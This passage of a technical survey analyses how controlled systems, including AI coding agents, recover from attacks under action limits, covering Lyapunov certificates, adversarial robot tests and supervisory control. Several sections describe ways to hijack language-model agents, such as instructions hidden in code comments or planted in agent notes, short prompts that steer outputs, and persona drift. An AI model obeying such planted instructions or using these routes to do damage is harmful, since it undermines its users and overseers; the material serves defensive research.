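Eslami and Yu tested the condition on a simulated plant with two modes, each stable by itself. They estimated λ = 0.609 per second and μ = 2.2, which gives a required dwell time of (ln 2.2)/0.609, or about 1.30 seconds. In runs without delay, the plant became unstable when the dwell time fell below about 1.2 seconds according to their text, or about 1.35 seconds according to the caption of their plot. A dwell time that guarantees stability cannot be below the true boundary, so the 1.30-second result is consistent with the figure in the text but not the one in the caption.

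The close match is also partly luck. Eslami and Yu took λ from the matrix of the slower mode, but their simulated plant also has a term that feeds back the delayed state. When the delay is zero, this term adds to the matrix, and the slower mode decays at only about 0.10 per second. With that rate and the same μ, the formula would require 7.7 seconds.

Two further runs combined all the mechanisms. In the stable run, adaptation used 0.120 of the 0.609 margin, delay used 0.075 and switching used 0.197, which left 0.217. In the unstable run, the three terms were 2.800, 0.500 and 1.971. Adaptation and switching each exceeded the same 0.609 margin, so this run does not test whether smaller amounts add up as the theorem assumes. The map of stable and unstable runs is better evidence that the mechanisms draw on the same margin, because the required dwell time rose steadily as the delay increased.

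Eslami and Yu enforce a dwell time, or minimum time between switches, by letting the agent change strategy only when a decision score crosses from one side of a band to the other. If the band extends at least h on either side of zero and the score changes at a rate of at most m, the dwell time is at least 2h/m. Their proof assumes that the state never leaves a bounded set, which an agent with limited actions may be unable to guarantee.

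### What a cap would change

The model has no limit on the size of the control input, and its decay condition must hold at every state. It therefore does not establish whether an agent whose actions are limited in size can recover.

The database with spreading errors shows what saturation would do to the condition. Take a = 0.5 per hour, b = 1, no outside push and a cap of 2,000 repairs per hour. With V = x² and repairs at full strength, V falls at the rate

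2(bū/x − a).

This is 3 per hour at 1,000 wrong records, 1 per hour at 2,000 and a third per hour at 3,000. At 4,000 it is zero. A decay rate of λ is thus available only in the region

x ≤ 2bū/(2a + λ).

If the combined loss from adaptation, delay and switching is 1 per hour, the condition can hold only below 2,000 wrong records, half of the recoverable set. Halving the cap lowers this limit to 1,000. Bursts of switching reduce the usable starting region further.

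Even a plant whose errors don't grow on their own (a = 0) fails the original condition under a cap. Its decay rate is 2bū/x, which is always positive but approaches zero as x grows. The agent therefore recovers from every state, but no single λ holds for all of them.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026) limit the agent's authority in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. Their model uses viability theory, which identifies the states from which a system can stay within its constraints forever. A supervising program may keep the current limits, tighten them or stop the agent, but it may not loosen them, so an attacker cannot trick it into relaxing a threshold.

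Marín and Chaudhary prove that the supervisor always has a permitted move, because it can always stop the agent. But stopping the agent does not stop errors from spreading in the database. And if the supervisor tightens a cap on repairs after every alarm, including false ones, it shrinks the set of states from which recovery is possible each time. They treat staying within the constraints without stopping the agent as a hypothesis that depends on how fast the agent drifts, and they leave it for future tests.

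### Bounded errors and input-to-state stability

A theory of attacks also has to say what happens while something keeps pushing the system. Input-to-state stability does this by bounding the state in terms of its starting point and the disturbance d:

|x(t)| ≤ f(|x(0)|, t) + g(largest |d| so far).

The term f decays to zero over time, and g is small when the disturbance is small. For example, in the system x′ = −x + d, a disturbance of size at most D keeps the state within |x(0)|·exp(−t) + D.

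The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, by Du and Chan, applies this idea to a language model that sets the targets or gains of a faster conventional controller. It treats the model's choice as the ideal choice plus an error. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of error, an error of size e disturbs the plant by at most Le, and input-to-state stability then bounds the plant's state. Du and Chan call the argument a design template, not a theorem, because its assumptions must be proved for each application.

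The hardest assumption to justify is the bound on the error. The template assumes only that large errors are improbable, which is much weaker than a hard limit. If each call has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an error too large to recover from, the chance of at least one such error in a thousand calls is 63 per cent. Du and Chan say that nobody can yet supply even this weaker bound in general, because language models remain confident when they are wrong. They consider this the field's most important open theoretical problem. In their classification, guarantees are strongest when engineers verify the model's output before using it and weakest when the model acts directly, as a coding agent does.

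With a cap, an unstable linear plant cannot recover from every state even without a disturbance, so the global form of the guarantee fails. Other plants may lose it too. *Remarks on input-to-state stability of collocated systems with saturated feedback* (2020) notes that, under saturation, a system that recovers from every state when undisturbed is not necessarily input-to-state stable. For example, an agent limited to 100 repairs per hour can clear any backlog of database errors if the errors do not spread and no new ones arrive, but a fault that adds 101 errors per hour makes the backlog grow forever.

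The remaining option is a regional guarantee, which covers a limited set of states and disturbances up to a limited size. *Regional Input-to-State Stability for Systems on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) fixes the permitted region in advance and looks for a bound on the input that keeps the state inside it. The limit (bū − D)/a for the database is a regional guarantee, since the region shrinks as D grows. For the heated rod described earlier, Mironchenko and colleagues found it easy to prove such a guarantee for disturbances too small to make the controller saturate. Estimating the region for larger disturbances is much harder, because its size depends on the disturbance.

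### Testing the assumptions on a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent must repair a damaged software project and may make at most ten file edits per run. This is an action budget, not a cap on action size, because one edit may change a single character or replace a whole file. The theorems about limited control depend on six assumptions that such an agent may not satisfy.

#### A measurable state and distance

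Zhang and colleagues judge stability by an agent's distance from its goal, but they leave the measure of distance to each task. For the coding agent, the number of failing tests is the obvious measure, but it can differ widely from the number of edits needed. A missing import may break 40 tests and need one edit, while 12 unrelated bugs may break 12 tests and need 12 edits. Because the budget limits edits, the relevant distance is the smallest number of edits that would repair the project. The recoverable set is then every project within ten edits of working order. In general, nobody can calculate that distance without finding the repair. This weakens the theory, because engineers cannot certify which projects belong to the recoverable set, even though the set exists.

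*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a drift score that a program can compute. By default, the score gives 60 per cent weight to broken rules and 40 per cent to how far the agent's recent mix of actions departs from that of a well-behaved session. It measures the agent's conduct more than the condition of the project. If the agent deleted a module an hour ago and has behaved normally since, the score may be close to zero even though the module is still missing, unless a rule checks for it.

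#### Known dynamics

Engineers know some parts of the coding agent's plant well. Files stay the same until something writes to them, and a compiler normally gives the same result for the same input. Engineers know much less about what other developers, scheduled jobs and users of a faulty release will do. Without equations for these actions, they cannot calculate an exact threshold such as bū/a.

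Proving that recovery is impossible requires less knowledge than proving that it is possible. If faults multiply at a rate of at least a and the agent can remove at most bū of them per hour, any number of faults above bū/a will grow, whatever else is true of the system. This half of the theorem therefore needs only those two bounds rather than a full model. Proving that recovery is possible also requires showing that nothing outside the model will interfere, which is rarely feasible for a live project.

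#### Proportional scaling

The scaling law for linear plants assumes that effects are proportional to actions, which is not true of file edits. If an outside service changes its interface and eleven files need updating, the program may be just as unusable after ten edits and work only after the eleventh. In another project, one edit to a shared configuration file may repair a hundred faults.

The scaling law therefore fails, but lowering the budget can never enlarge the recoverable set, because every sequence of actions allowed under a budget of ten edits is also allowed under a budget of eleven. A lower budget can still improve the results of a particular agent that would have used the eleventh edit badly.

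#### Actions that the agent can reverse

A linear controller with symmetric limits can counter any push u with the opposite push −u, but many of an agent's actions have no opposite. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) calls a write irreversible if no operation available to the agent at recovery time can restore the previous state with the information the agent then has. Under this definition, a limit can make an action irreversible. If a hijacked agent uses six of its ten edits to do damage, and each harmful edit takes one edit to undo, the remaining four cannot undo all six. With a budget of B edits, the agent can undo at most B/2 harmful edits one by one.

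A bulk undo removes this restriction for some actions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a command that restores tracked files to their state before an earlier user prompt, so one step can reverse ten harmful edits. The command does not restore files that the agent changed through shell commands, and it usually misses changes made by other sessions or by most subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). A limit on file edits therefore restricts the actions that are easiest to reverse. If the agent may also run shell commands, a single command can alter hundreds of files without counting toward that limit.

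The recovery program of El Hamraoui and colleagues works backwards through the agent's log to find where the agent left its task, and sorts the agent's writes into reversible and irreversible changes. The program resets the conversation only if the agent has written nothing since it went off course. Otherwise it calls a human, because resetting the conversation does not undo changes to the project. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic reversal of writes to future work. The recovery theorems do not hold for irreversible writes, so a budget can help there only by keeping the number of those writes small.

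#### A fixed policy

A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a run, but its next action also depends on its context, which changes at every step. The term Lρ in Eslami and Yu's condition covers only gradual change. One instruction hidden in a code comment may alter the agent's behaviour at the next step, so no useful bound ρ exists.

If the context counts as part of the state, the policy is fixed again. The safe set must then exclude contexts with harmful instructions, and the attacker can change part of the state just by writing text. Resetting the conversation removes a harmful instruction, but El Hamraoui and colleagues point out that the agent will read it again if the poisoned document is still there. They propose giving the restarted agent a record of what went wrong.

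Results about the recoverable set still hold when the policy changes, but a region of attraction applies only to one model in one harness. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which changing only the harness raised a model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. A routine software update may therefore invalidate a measured region of attraction.

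#### Bounded disturbances

A limit of ten edits restricts how many mistakes the agent can make, but not how much damage each one does. Restricting how much untrusted text the agent reads does not limit the damage either. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that prompts of ten tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer could steer language models to any of the 75 most likely next tokens in at least 85 per cent of cases.

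A second agent that checks the first may also help less than expected. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had two instances of the same model work in sequence, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one failed. Multiplying their separate failure rates would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that a harmful edit gets past both.

The bounded-disturbance results hold only when something outside the agent enforces a limit measured in units of harm, as a bank does with a spending limit, and there is no other way to cause the same harm.

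### When the policy is the plant

If the language model itself is the plant, the ten-edit budget limits its output but not its input text. The model's state includes its context and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

The budget can still affect the model through the outside world. If the agent keeps notes in a file, limiting its edits gives it fewer chances to store a harmful instruction that it will read in a later run. But the budget cannot remove an instruction already in the context or stop another person from planting one. It can also keep a planted instruction in place, because an agent that has used all its edits cannot delete it from its notes.

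How hard a model is to bring back depends on whether a disturbance to its internal state persists. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open-weight models and found a direction in the activations that separates the usual assistant persona from others, such as ghosts and prophets. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding conversations but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position along this direction, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply.

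The current input thus seems to matter more than the previous position, which is encouraging for recovery because a new message may be enough to bring the model back. However, the evidence covers only one axis, and each message also depends on the conversation so far. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) suggests, less encouragingly, that planted content draws the agent back to a contaminated state. It supports this with experiments on persistence, but presents the Lyapunov description only as an interpretation, since nobody has access to a deployed system's true state space or the rule by which it changes.

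Lu and colleagues also tried a limit on the internal state itself. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction of the assistant axis and c is the chosen minimum, they replace h with

h + v·max(c − ⟨h, v⟩, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. Positions above c stay as they are, and lower ones move up to c. Applied to several layers at once, this reduced harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Many attacks still succeeded, which is unsurprising because the method restricts only one direction. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, for example, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

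A developer without access to the activations has to correct the model through text. Cheng and colleagues asked small language models for stories with a given formality score between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told them the requested and actual scores. The models often overshot the target instead of settling on it. Larger models did better at following a single request, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by 0.33.

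## Computed guarantees for neural-network controllers

Engineers can compute a region of attraction for small neural networks that control plants with a few state variables, but not for language models, which are far too large and whose surroundings are too poorly known. The methods for linear systems do not apply directly to neural networks, because they assume the policy is a weighted sum of the state variables, cut off at the cap. Engineers therefore often make the Lyapunov function a neural network too, train it together with the policy, and use a solver to prove that it decreases.

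### Training a policy together with its proof

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe a typical procedure. One network turns the state into an action, and another turns it into a number V. The program subtracts each network's output at the target from its output elsewhere, so both are exactly zero there. It also rescales the state variables to lie between −1 and 1, which gives a rescaled state z. Training then penalises every sampled state at which V is not clearly positive or does not clearly fall. If V′ is the rate at which V changes under the policy, the penalty for not falling is

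max(0, V′(z) + 0.01·|z|²).

Random samples miss rare failures, so between rounds of training the program starts from many trial states, moves each one in the direction that increases the penalty, and adds any failures it finds to the training set. When this search finds no more failures, the program switches to a solver called dReal.

The solver divides the state space into boxes and computes an upper bound on V′ for each whole box. In Tedrake's one-line example, V changes at the rate −x² + x⁴. For x between 0.5 and 0.9, −x² is at most −0.25 and x⁴ is at most 0.66, so V′ is at most 0.41. A positive bound doesn't show that V falls, so the solver splits the interval. The bounds are then −0.01 from 0.5 to 0.7, −0.08 from 0.7 to 0.8, −0.12 from 0.8 to 0.85, and −0.07 from 0.85 to 0.9. All four are negative, so V falls at every point between 0.5 and 0.9, not only at sampled points.

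If a box reaches a preset minimum size and its bound is still not negative, the solver reports a possible violation. A successful check is a proof, but a reported violation may be a false alarm. After a failed check, the program samples states around the reported box and resumes training.

The method always fails close to the target, where V′ approaches zero. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target and cover it with a quadratic certificate for the linear approximation. That step needs a bound on the curvature of the plant's equations inside the ball. They estimate the bound from dense samples, so this part of the guarantee is not fully proved. In their example with an input limit, the ball has a radius of 0.04 and the argument would work for a radius of up to 0.062, so the conclusion holds unless the true curvature is more than about 1.5 times the largest sampled value.

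Even if V falls throughout a box, some states in the box may not recover, because a path can leave the box while V is still falling. The certified region is therefore a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box, and it can be much smaller.

The proof covers only the equations that the engineer gives the solver. Hu and colleagues assume that the plant's equations combine a list of known functions, such as products of two state variables, with unknown coefficients that they calculate from measurements. The list may include extra functions, but if it omits one that the plant's equations contain, the proof applies to equations that do not describe the real plant.

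### Building the cap into the network

An engineer can have the solver check the cap as an additional condition, penalise excessive requests during training, or design the network so that it cannot make them. Hu and colleagues chose the last option. If N is the raw output of the policy network, the action is

u = ū·tanh(N(z) − N(0)),

where tanh is a smooth function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. They argue that checking the limit in the solver would add substantially to its work, and that penalties would distract training from the Lyapunov conditions. A penalty alone would not guarantee that the policy respects the limit either. The rescaling also helps to keep the training of one network from dominating that of the other.

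With this design, the applied action always equals the requested one, so the proof covers what the plant receives. However, tanh is nearly flat close to the limits, so its slope gives the search for failures little guidance. Hu and colleagues added a search that does not use slopes, in which a swarm of 1,000 trial states moves towards the worst failures found so far. The method also uses the smaller limit in both directions if the two differ, so an actuator that can push by 5 one way and 2 the other can use only 2 each way.

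The proof also covers only one limit. If an operator lowers the limit after training, the plant cuts back some of the network's commands, and the proof no longer applies. Engineers would have to repeat the check for the new limit and probably retrain the network.

The example with an input limit is an electromagnet that holds an 84-gram iron ball 7 millimetres below it. The state variables are the magnetic flux, the gap and the ball's momentum. Holding the ball still takes about 2.8 volts, and the policy may add or subtract up to 2 volts. Hu and colleagues calculated the plant's coefficients from 50 measurements. Outside the small neighbourhood around the target, dReal confirmed that V falls throughout a box in which the gap differs from its target by up to 1.5 millimetres. Hu and colleagues report the certified region as a level of V and a plot, but don't give its volume or the computing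 time. V also falls in an area beyond the certified region, and they take this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger. This is plausible but unproved, since paths that start in that area may leave it.

Hu and colleagues certify the magnet at only one voltage limit, but their equations allow a rough calculation for others. Near the target, the plant has one growing mode, in which errors double about every 14 milliseconds. As in the database, the largest recoverable error in that mode is proportional to the limit. In the linear approximation, a limit of 2 volts is enough to recover from every state in the box. Below about 1.5 volts, no policy could recover from the worst corner of the box, where the gap is too wide, the flux is too weak and the ball is falling.

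### The shape of the Lyapunov function

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) asked which kind of network makes the best Lyapunov function. They ran their tests on a pendulum with a torque limit of 6 newton metres and a circle-following car with a steering limit of 40 degrees. Both systems have two state variables, and the policy network has only 177 parameters.

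Their networks consist mainly of ReLU units, which output max(0, input). A mixed-integer solver treats each unit as either on or off and replaces the plant's curved equations with straight-line bounds. It then computes an upper bound on how much V can change in one time step. If this bound is negative, V falls everywhere in that part of the state space. A cap fits this method well because it can be written exactly with two such units:

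sat(u) = −ū + max(0, u + ū) − max(0, u − ū).

Ledesma Martin and Pauli list the input limits among the plants' parameters but do not describe how the network or the solver enforces them.

An ordinary network can produce a V that is negative somewhere, so the solver must check its sign as well. The most successful alternative, a PLNet, avoids that check. It computes V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network built so that the distance between two outputs is always between μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. V is then positive everywhere except at the target. The ratio ν/μ also limits how elongated the regions V ≤ c can be.

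For the pendulum, the solver first checks a square that extends to 12 radians in angle and 12 radians per second in speed. If this succeeds, it checks each surrounding ring in turn until a check fails or the square reaches 30 in each direction. The networks need no retraining. The state moves in steps and could jump over the square's edge, so c must be smaller than every value of V in a band outside the square that is wide enough that no single step from the square can cross it.

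The table gives average certified areas and total computing times, including training, over five runs.

| Lyapunov function | Pendulum: initial area | Pendulum: enlarged area | Pendulum: time (s) | Car: initial area | Car: enlarged area | Car: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 |
| Convex network | 50 | 256 | 239 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 107 |
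| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 243 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 |

The initial square for the pendulum has an area of 576, so even the PLNet certified less than a quarter of it. For the car, the traditional quadratic function certified more than twice the PLNet's area in half the time. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic function generalises better outside the region used for training.

The certified area also depends heavily on the designer's settings. With the plant and torque limit unchanged and μ fixed at 0.5, raising ν from 1 to 16 reduced the pendulum's enlarged area from 1,511 to 232, in one run per setting. By comparison, halving the action limit of a linear plant with two state variables and a fixed policy would only quarter the area. To measure the effect of an action limit, an experimenter would therefore have to keep the method fixed and repeat the training many times at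 each limit.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli use one input limit per plant, and neither plant is well suited to comparing different limits. Gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 newton metres on the pendulum, about an eighth of what the motor can deliver. The motor can therefore lift the arm from any angle, unlike the motor in the experiment by Gross and colleagues. Every state is recoverable, and the certified area is finite only because of the policy and the method of proof. For the car, small displacements from the intended circle don't grow on their own. If the driver holds the steering wheel still after one, the car drives another circle beside the intended one.

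The proof also assumes that the pendulum moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, at constant speed within each step. At full torque, a real arm would turn about 0.2 radians (11 degrees) further in one step than this model predicts, and the certificate does not account for the difference. The certificate also excludes a small region around the target, so it can show at best that the state ends up near it.

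### Lyapunov problems in the verification competitions

An annual competition tests how well solvers handle such problems under a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describe a benchmark named LSNC-ReLU. The controlled system is a drone that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, so the solver only has to handle ReLU units. The complete problem has 275 parameters. In 2026, the benchmark consisted of 80 problems with an average time limit of 27 seconds. Each problem concerns the Lyapunov conditions in a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

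Each solved problem therefore covers only one ring and only the network that approximates the drone. To extend the result to the drone itself, engineers would have to bound the network's prediction error and show that V falls by more than this error could add to it. They would also need rings that together cover the whole region.

A related benchmark, cersyve, contains control tasks with two to six state variables. The solver must check that a proposed safety certificate respects the task's constraints and that the controlled state never leaves the certified set. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the winning solver of 2025, α,β-CROWN, settled all 12 problems, finding six certificates correct and six false. Some failures are unsurprising because the benchmark includes networks from before and after fine-tuning, but they show why a trained certificate needs an independent check.

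Solvers make mistakes too. One called CORA settled 11 of the 12 problems but also gave a wrong answer, and the penalty left it with a negative score. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN, which won again with 3,164 problems solved. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The organisers eventually want to require solvers to output proofs that other programs can check.

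The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but there the solver checks only changes to the pixels of given pictures, whereas a Lyapunov function has to decrease at every state in a region. If a solver had to divide each variable's range into 100 parts, two variables would give 10,000 boxes and six would give a trillion. Solvers avoid most of this work by splitting only where necessary, but the growth in boxes helps explain why the certified plants are so small. For an AI agent, such a certificate is more realistic for a simple fallback policy that takes a few numbers as input than for the language model itself.

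### When the observation may be false

In these examples, the policy receives the true state. Hu and colleagues allow for errors in the data used to calculate a plant's coefficients. In their pendulum example, measurements of the state's rate of change can be off by up to 0.01, and the proof covers every set of coefficients consistent with those measurements. But that example has no input limit, and the policy still acts on the exact state. A deployed controller reads its sensors continually, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can alter those readings.

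Suppose that an attacker can shift the observation by any e of size up to ε. The policy π then acts on x + e, while the plant continues from x. If f gives the plant's next state, the proof must show that

V(f(x, π(x + e))) < V(x)

for every state in the region and every permitted e. The solver has to search over the false readings as well as the states, so a plant with three state variables becomes a problem with six unknowns. The condition cannot hold close to an unstable target, because the attacker can make a small error look like no error at all. The most that engineers can prove is a return to some neighbourhood of the target.

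An existing certificate covers false readings only if V falls fast enough to offset their effect, and the proven margin can be tiny. For the magnet, the proof guarantees that V falls at a rate of at least 0.01 at a distance of 1 from the target, in rescaled units. One volt changes the rescaled flux at a rate of 667 per second. If V has a slope of 1 with respect to the flux, a false reading that shifts the voltage by 15 microvolts uses up the whole proven margin. The actual margin may be much larger, but proving it would require a new check.

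The database without an outside fault shows how false readings interact with the cap. Suppose that the agent requests k repairs per hour for each wrong record it sees, and that an attacker can hide up to ε wrong records. The count x falls as long as

bk(x − ε) > ax and bū > ax.

The agent therefore brings any count below bū/a down to bkε/(bk − a), provided that

ε < ū·(b/a − 1/k).

With a = 0.5 per hour, b = 1, k = 2 and 300 hidden records, the agent reduces any backlog below 4,000 records to about 400 under a cap of 2,000 repairs per hour. It can tolerate up to 3,000 hidden records under this cap, and up to 1,500 if the cap is halved. A more cautious agent with k = 0.8 can tolerate 1,500 under the full cap and 750 under the halved cap. If the attacker hides more records than the agent can tolerate, the agent cannot reduce any backlog. Lowering the cap therefore lowers the number of hidden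 records the agent can tolerate in the same proportion.

This calculation needs a known limit on the deception. An engineer may be able to justify one for a physical sensor, for example by comparing its readings with those of a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach. For an agent that reads web pages, a cap on the number of altered words would not provide the limit the calculation needs.

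## Simulated attacks on learned controllers

Most learned controllers are too large for such proofs, so researchers attack them in simulation and count the failures. These controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the controller to increase a numerical reward, such as the distance a robot walks. The evidence is weaker than a proof, because a controller that survives one attack may still fail under a better one, but simulation can test robots with dozens of joints.

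### Observations, commands and pushes

Falsifying a policy's observations is a hijack, like showing the shopping agent a false price. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) traces the idea to attacks that slightly altered the screen image shown to video-game-playing policies. Robust policies for robots are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), false readings made a simulated four-legged robot deviate from its gait after about 1.5 seconds and then lose its balance. Training against the attack restored part of the robot's performance.

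An attacker can also use a cap to choose which movements to induce. *ExecGap* (2026) describes an attack on robots that choose their movements based on camera images. The attack alters the images so that the robot attempts movements for which its torque limits allow little acceleration.

A second kind of attack changes the commands on their way to the motors. Otomo and colleagues multiplied each joint's torque by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and searched for the most harmful combination, with 1,000 simulated walks for each strength of attack. A four-legged robot lost much of its reward once the factors could differ from 1 by 0.3. The worst attack strengthened the torques in its main walking leg, which pushed the body upwards and tended to make it fall. A humanoid was unaffected even when the factors could differ from 1 by 0.5, perhaps because it had learned to avoid falling after falling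 often in training.

Such an attack is a hijack if the cap acts on the altered command, and an external perturbation if the attacker adds torque after the cap. Multiplying the torque is an intermediate case, because the attacker's effect shrinks as the command does. If an attacker weakens the database agent's repairs by 30 per cent after the cap, and there is no outside fault, the number of wrong records the agent can recover from falls from 4,000 to 2,800 under a cap of 2,000 repairs per hour, and from 2,000 to 1,400 under a cap of 1,000, a loss of 30 per cent under either cap. *BAPR* (2026) proves that a policy can fully compensate for a known change in its actuators only if the command it would need stays within the action limits, so knowing about the attack isn't enough near the limit.

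Action-robust training prepares a policy for corrupted commands. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares two versions. In the first, an adversary's action replaces the controller's with a probability of 10 per cent. In the second, the robot always carries out a mixture of 90 per cent of the controller's action and 10 per cent of the adversary's. If the controller and the adversary have the same cap on their actions, the controller in the second version can cancel the worst interference and still have 80 per cent of its strength left. On an undisturbed single pendulum, the two versions had about seven and thirteen times the control cost of an ordinary policy, respectively.

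In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which dates from 2017, a controller learns to withstand physical pushes, a type of external perturbation, while a second policy, the adversary, learns to push the robot as harmfully as possible. Lee and Lee point out that the adversary may learn faster than the controller and push so hard that training becomes unstable.

Attackers can combine these methods. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that well-chosen sequences of small disturbances could defeat even state-of-the-art controllers for four-legged robots. According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), the 2024 study's combined attacks on steering commands, observations and the body succeeded where attacks of one kind did not. Testing each kind of attack separately would miss this danger, as with the combined kick and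 hijack of the database.

### A lower reward is not a failed recovery

Many experiments report only the reward. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) attacked three simulated robots by changing each joint's torque by up to 30 or 50 per cent. They then trained the policies further under attack. The scores below are averaged over 500 episodes and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

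| Robot | Largest torque change | Original policy, no attack | Original policy, attacked | Retrained policy, no attack | Retrained policy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 30% | 111 | 14 | 84 | 84 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 30% | 97 | 12 | 90 | 55 |
| Ant (four legs) | 50% | 120 | −21 | 130 | 92 |

Retraining clearly helped, but the scores do not measure how often the robots regained their balance. At each step, the Hopper earns its forward speed plus one point, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stands still for 900 steps therefore earns about 900 points, the same as one that runs at a speed of 2 for 300 steps and then falls, which ends the episode. Ayabe and colleagues say that their method would need to be reformulated for saturation, so the results do not extend to a lower torque limit.

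*SafeExplorer* (2026) counts falls separately from reward. It pairs a main policy with a recovery policy and adds random noise to the actions of both. At a noise level of 0.1, the HalfCheetah's reward was 39 per cent lower than without noise, and it fell 2.4 times as often. At 0.2, its reward was 60 per cent lower and it fell ten times as often, though the number of falls varied greatly between runs. The noise at this level was about as large as the recovery policy's actions. This result matches the theory, in which the recoverable set disappears when the disturbance is as strong as the controller. However, a deliberate attack could do more harm than random noise of the same size.

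### Pushes against a fixed limit

Lee and Lee also report falls in their harder task, which is to balance two linked poles on a cart that can move one metre either way. During training, an adversary pushed the upper pole with a force of up to 5. Their method discourages the adversary from pushing harder unless the extra harm is more than proportionate to the extra force. In the tests, a constant force replaced the adversary, and each method ran for 1,000 episodes at each force, with 50 episodes for each of 20 separately trained policies.

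With the new method, no episodes ended in a fall at forces up to 2, and 8 per cent did at a force of 4. With the five main alternatives, 54 to 100 per cent of episodes ended in a fall at a force of 4. At a force of 6, which was beyond the training range, 78 per cent ended in a fall with the new method and 87 to 100 per cent with the others.

The motor's limit probably didn't cause these falls, because at full strength the motor can push the cart with a force of 500, more than 80 times the largest push on the pole. The policies and the short track are more likely causes. The experiment therefore shows how much the region of attraction can vary between policies with the same cap, but little about what a lower cap would do. Avoiding a fall is also a weaker result than returning upright, since each episode lasted at most four seconds and the push never stopped.

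Experiments on humanoid robots measure recovery more directly. Liu (2026), in *RecoverFormer*, pushed a simulated 35-kilogram robot for a tenth of a second and required it to return to stable standing within ten seconds. The robot recovered in all 200 trials at 100 newtons and in 68 per cent of trials at 300 newtons. Liu lists torque limits among the conditions tested but gives no result for them. The paper also reports two recovery rates, 85 and 93.5 per cent, for what appears to be the same 150-newton test.

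*ADP* (2026) measures the largest impulse (force times duration) from which a robot recovers in more than 80 per cent of trials. Its policy reached 115.5 newton-seconds. Repeating the measurement at several torque limits would show how quickly the region of attraction shrinks as the limit tightens.

### What happens when the torque limit changes

A search of recent robotics research found no experiment that varied the action limit and the attack together, though one may exist. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *HiFAR*. They trained a humanoid robot 118 centimetres tall to get up after a fall. In simulation, they lowered the robot's torque limits without retraining it. In separate tests at the full limits, they pushed it for 0.2 seconds while it was getting up. The table gives the number of successful recoveries in ten trials.

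| Condition | Starting face down | Starting on its back |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the torque limit, no push | 10 | 10 |
| 75% of the torque limit, no push | 10 | 6 |
| Full limit, 200 newtons along the body | 10 | 10 |
| Full limit, 250 newtons along the body | 8 | 10 |
| Full limit, 300 newtons along the body | 0 | 6 |
| Full limit, 200 newtons sideways | 9 | 10 |
| Full limit, 250 newtons sideways | 1 | 0 |

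With only ten trials, a split as uneven as ten successes against six would occur in about 9 per cent of comparisons even if the lower limit made no difference. The pushes also came at a fixed moment, whereas an attacker could wait until a push would do the most harm.

The robot coped better with less torque when it started face down, but better with pushes along the body when it started on its back. An engineer therefore can't measure its safety margin with one kind of test and apply the result to another. The robot got up from its back in all ten trials at 85 per cent of the torque limit, and in all ten with a push of 250 newtons, but the results don't show what would happen under both conditions together. The combination might stop it from getting up, because it uses the same motors to resist a push and to lift its body.

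An older experiment gives a rough idea of how the action limit relates to the largest push a controller can withstand. In *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated humanoid could apply about 210 newton metres of torque at the ankle against a forward push but only 110 against a backward one, because the foot extends further in front of the ankle than behind it. It withstood impulses of up to 72.8 newton-seconds forwards and 42.6 backwards. With 1.9 times the torque, it withstood 1.7 times the push, which is close to the proportional relation for linear plants. This is only one comparison, and the two directions differ in more than torque.

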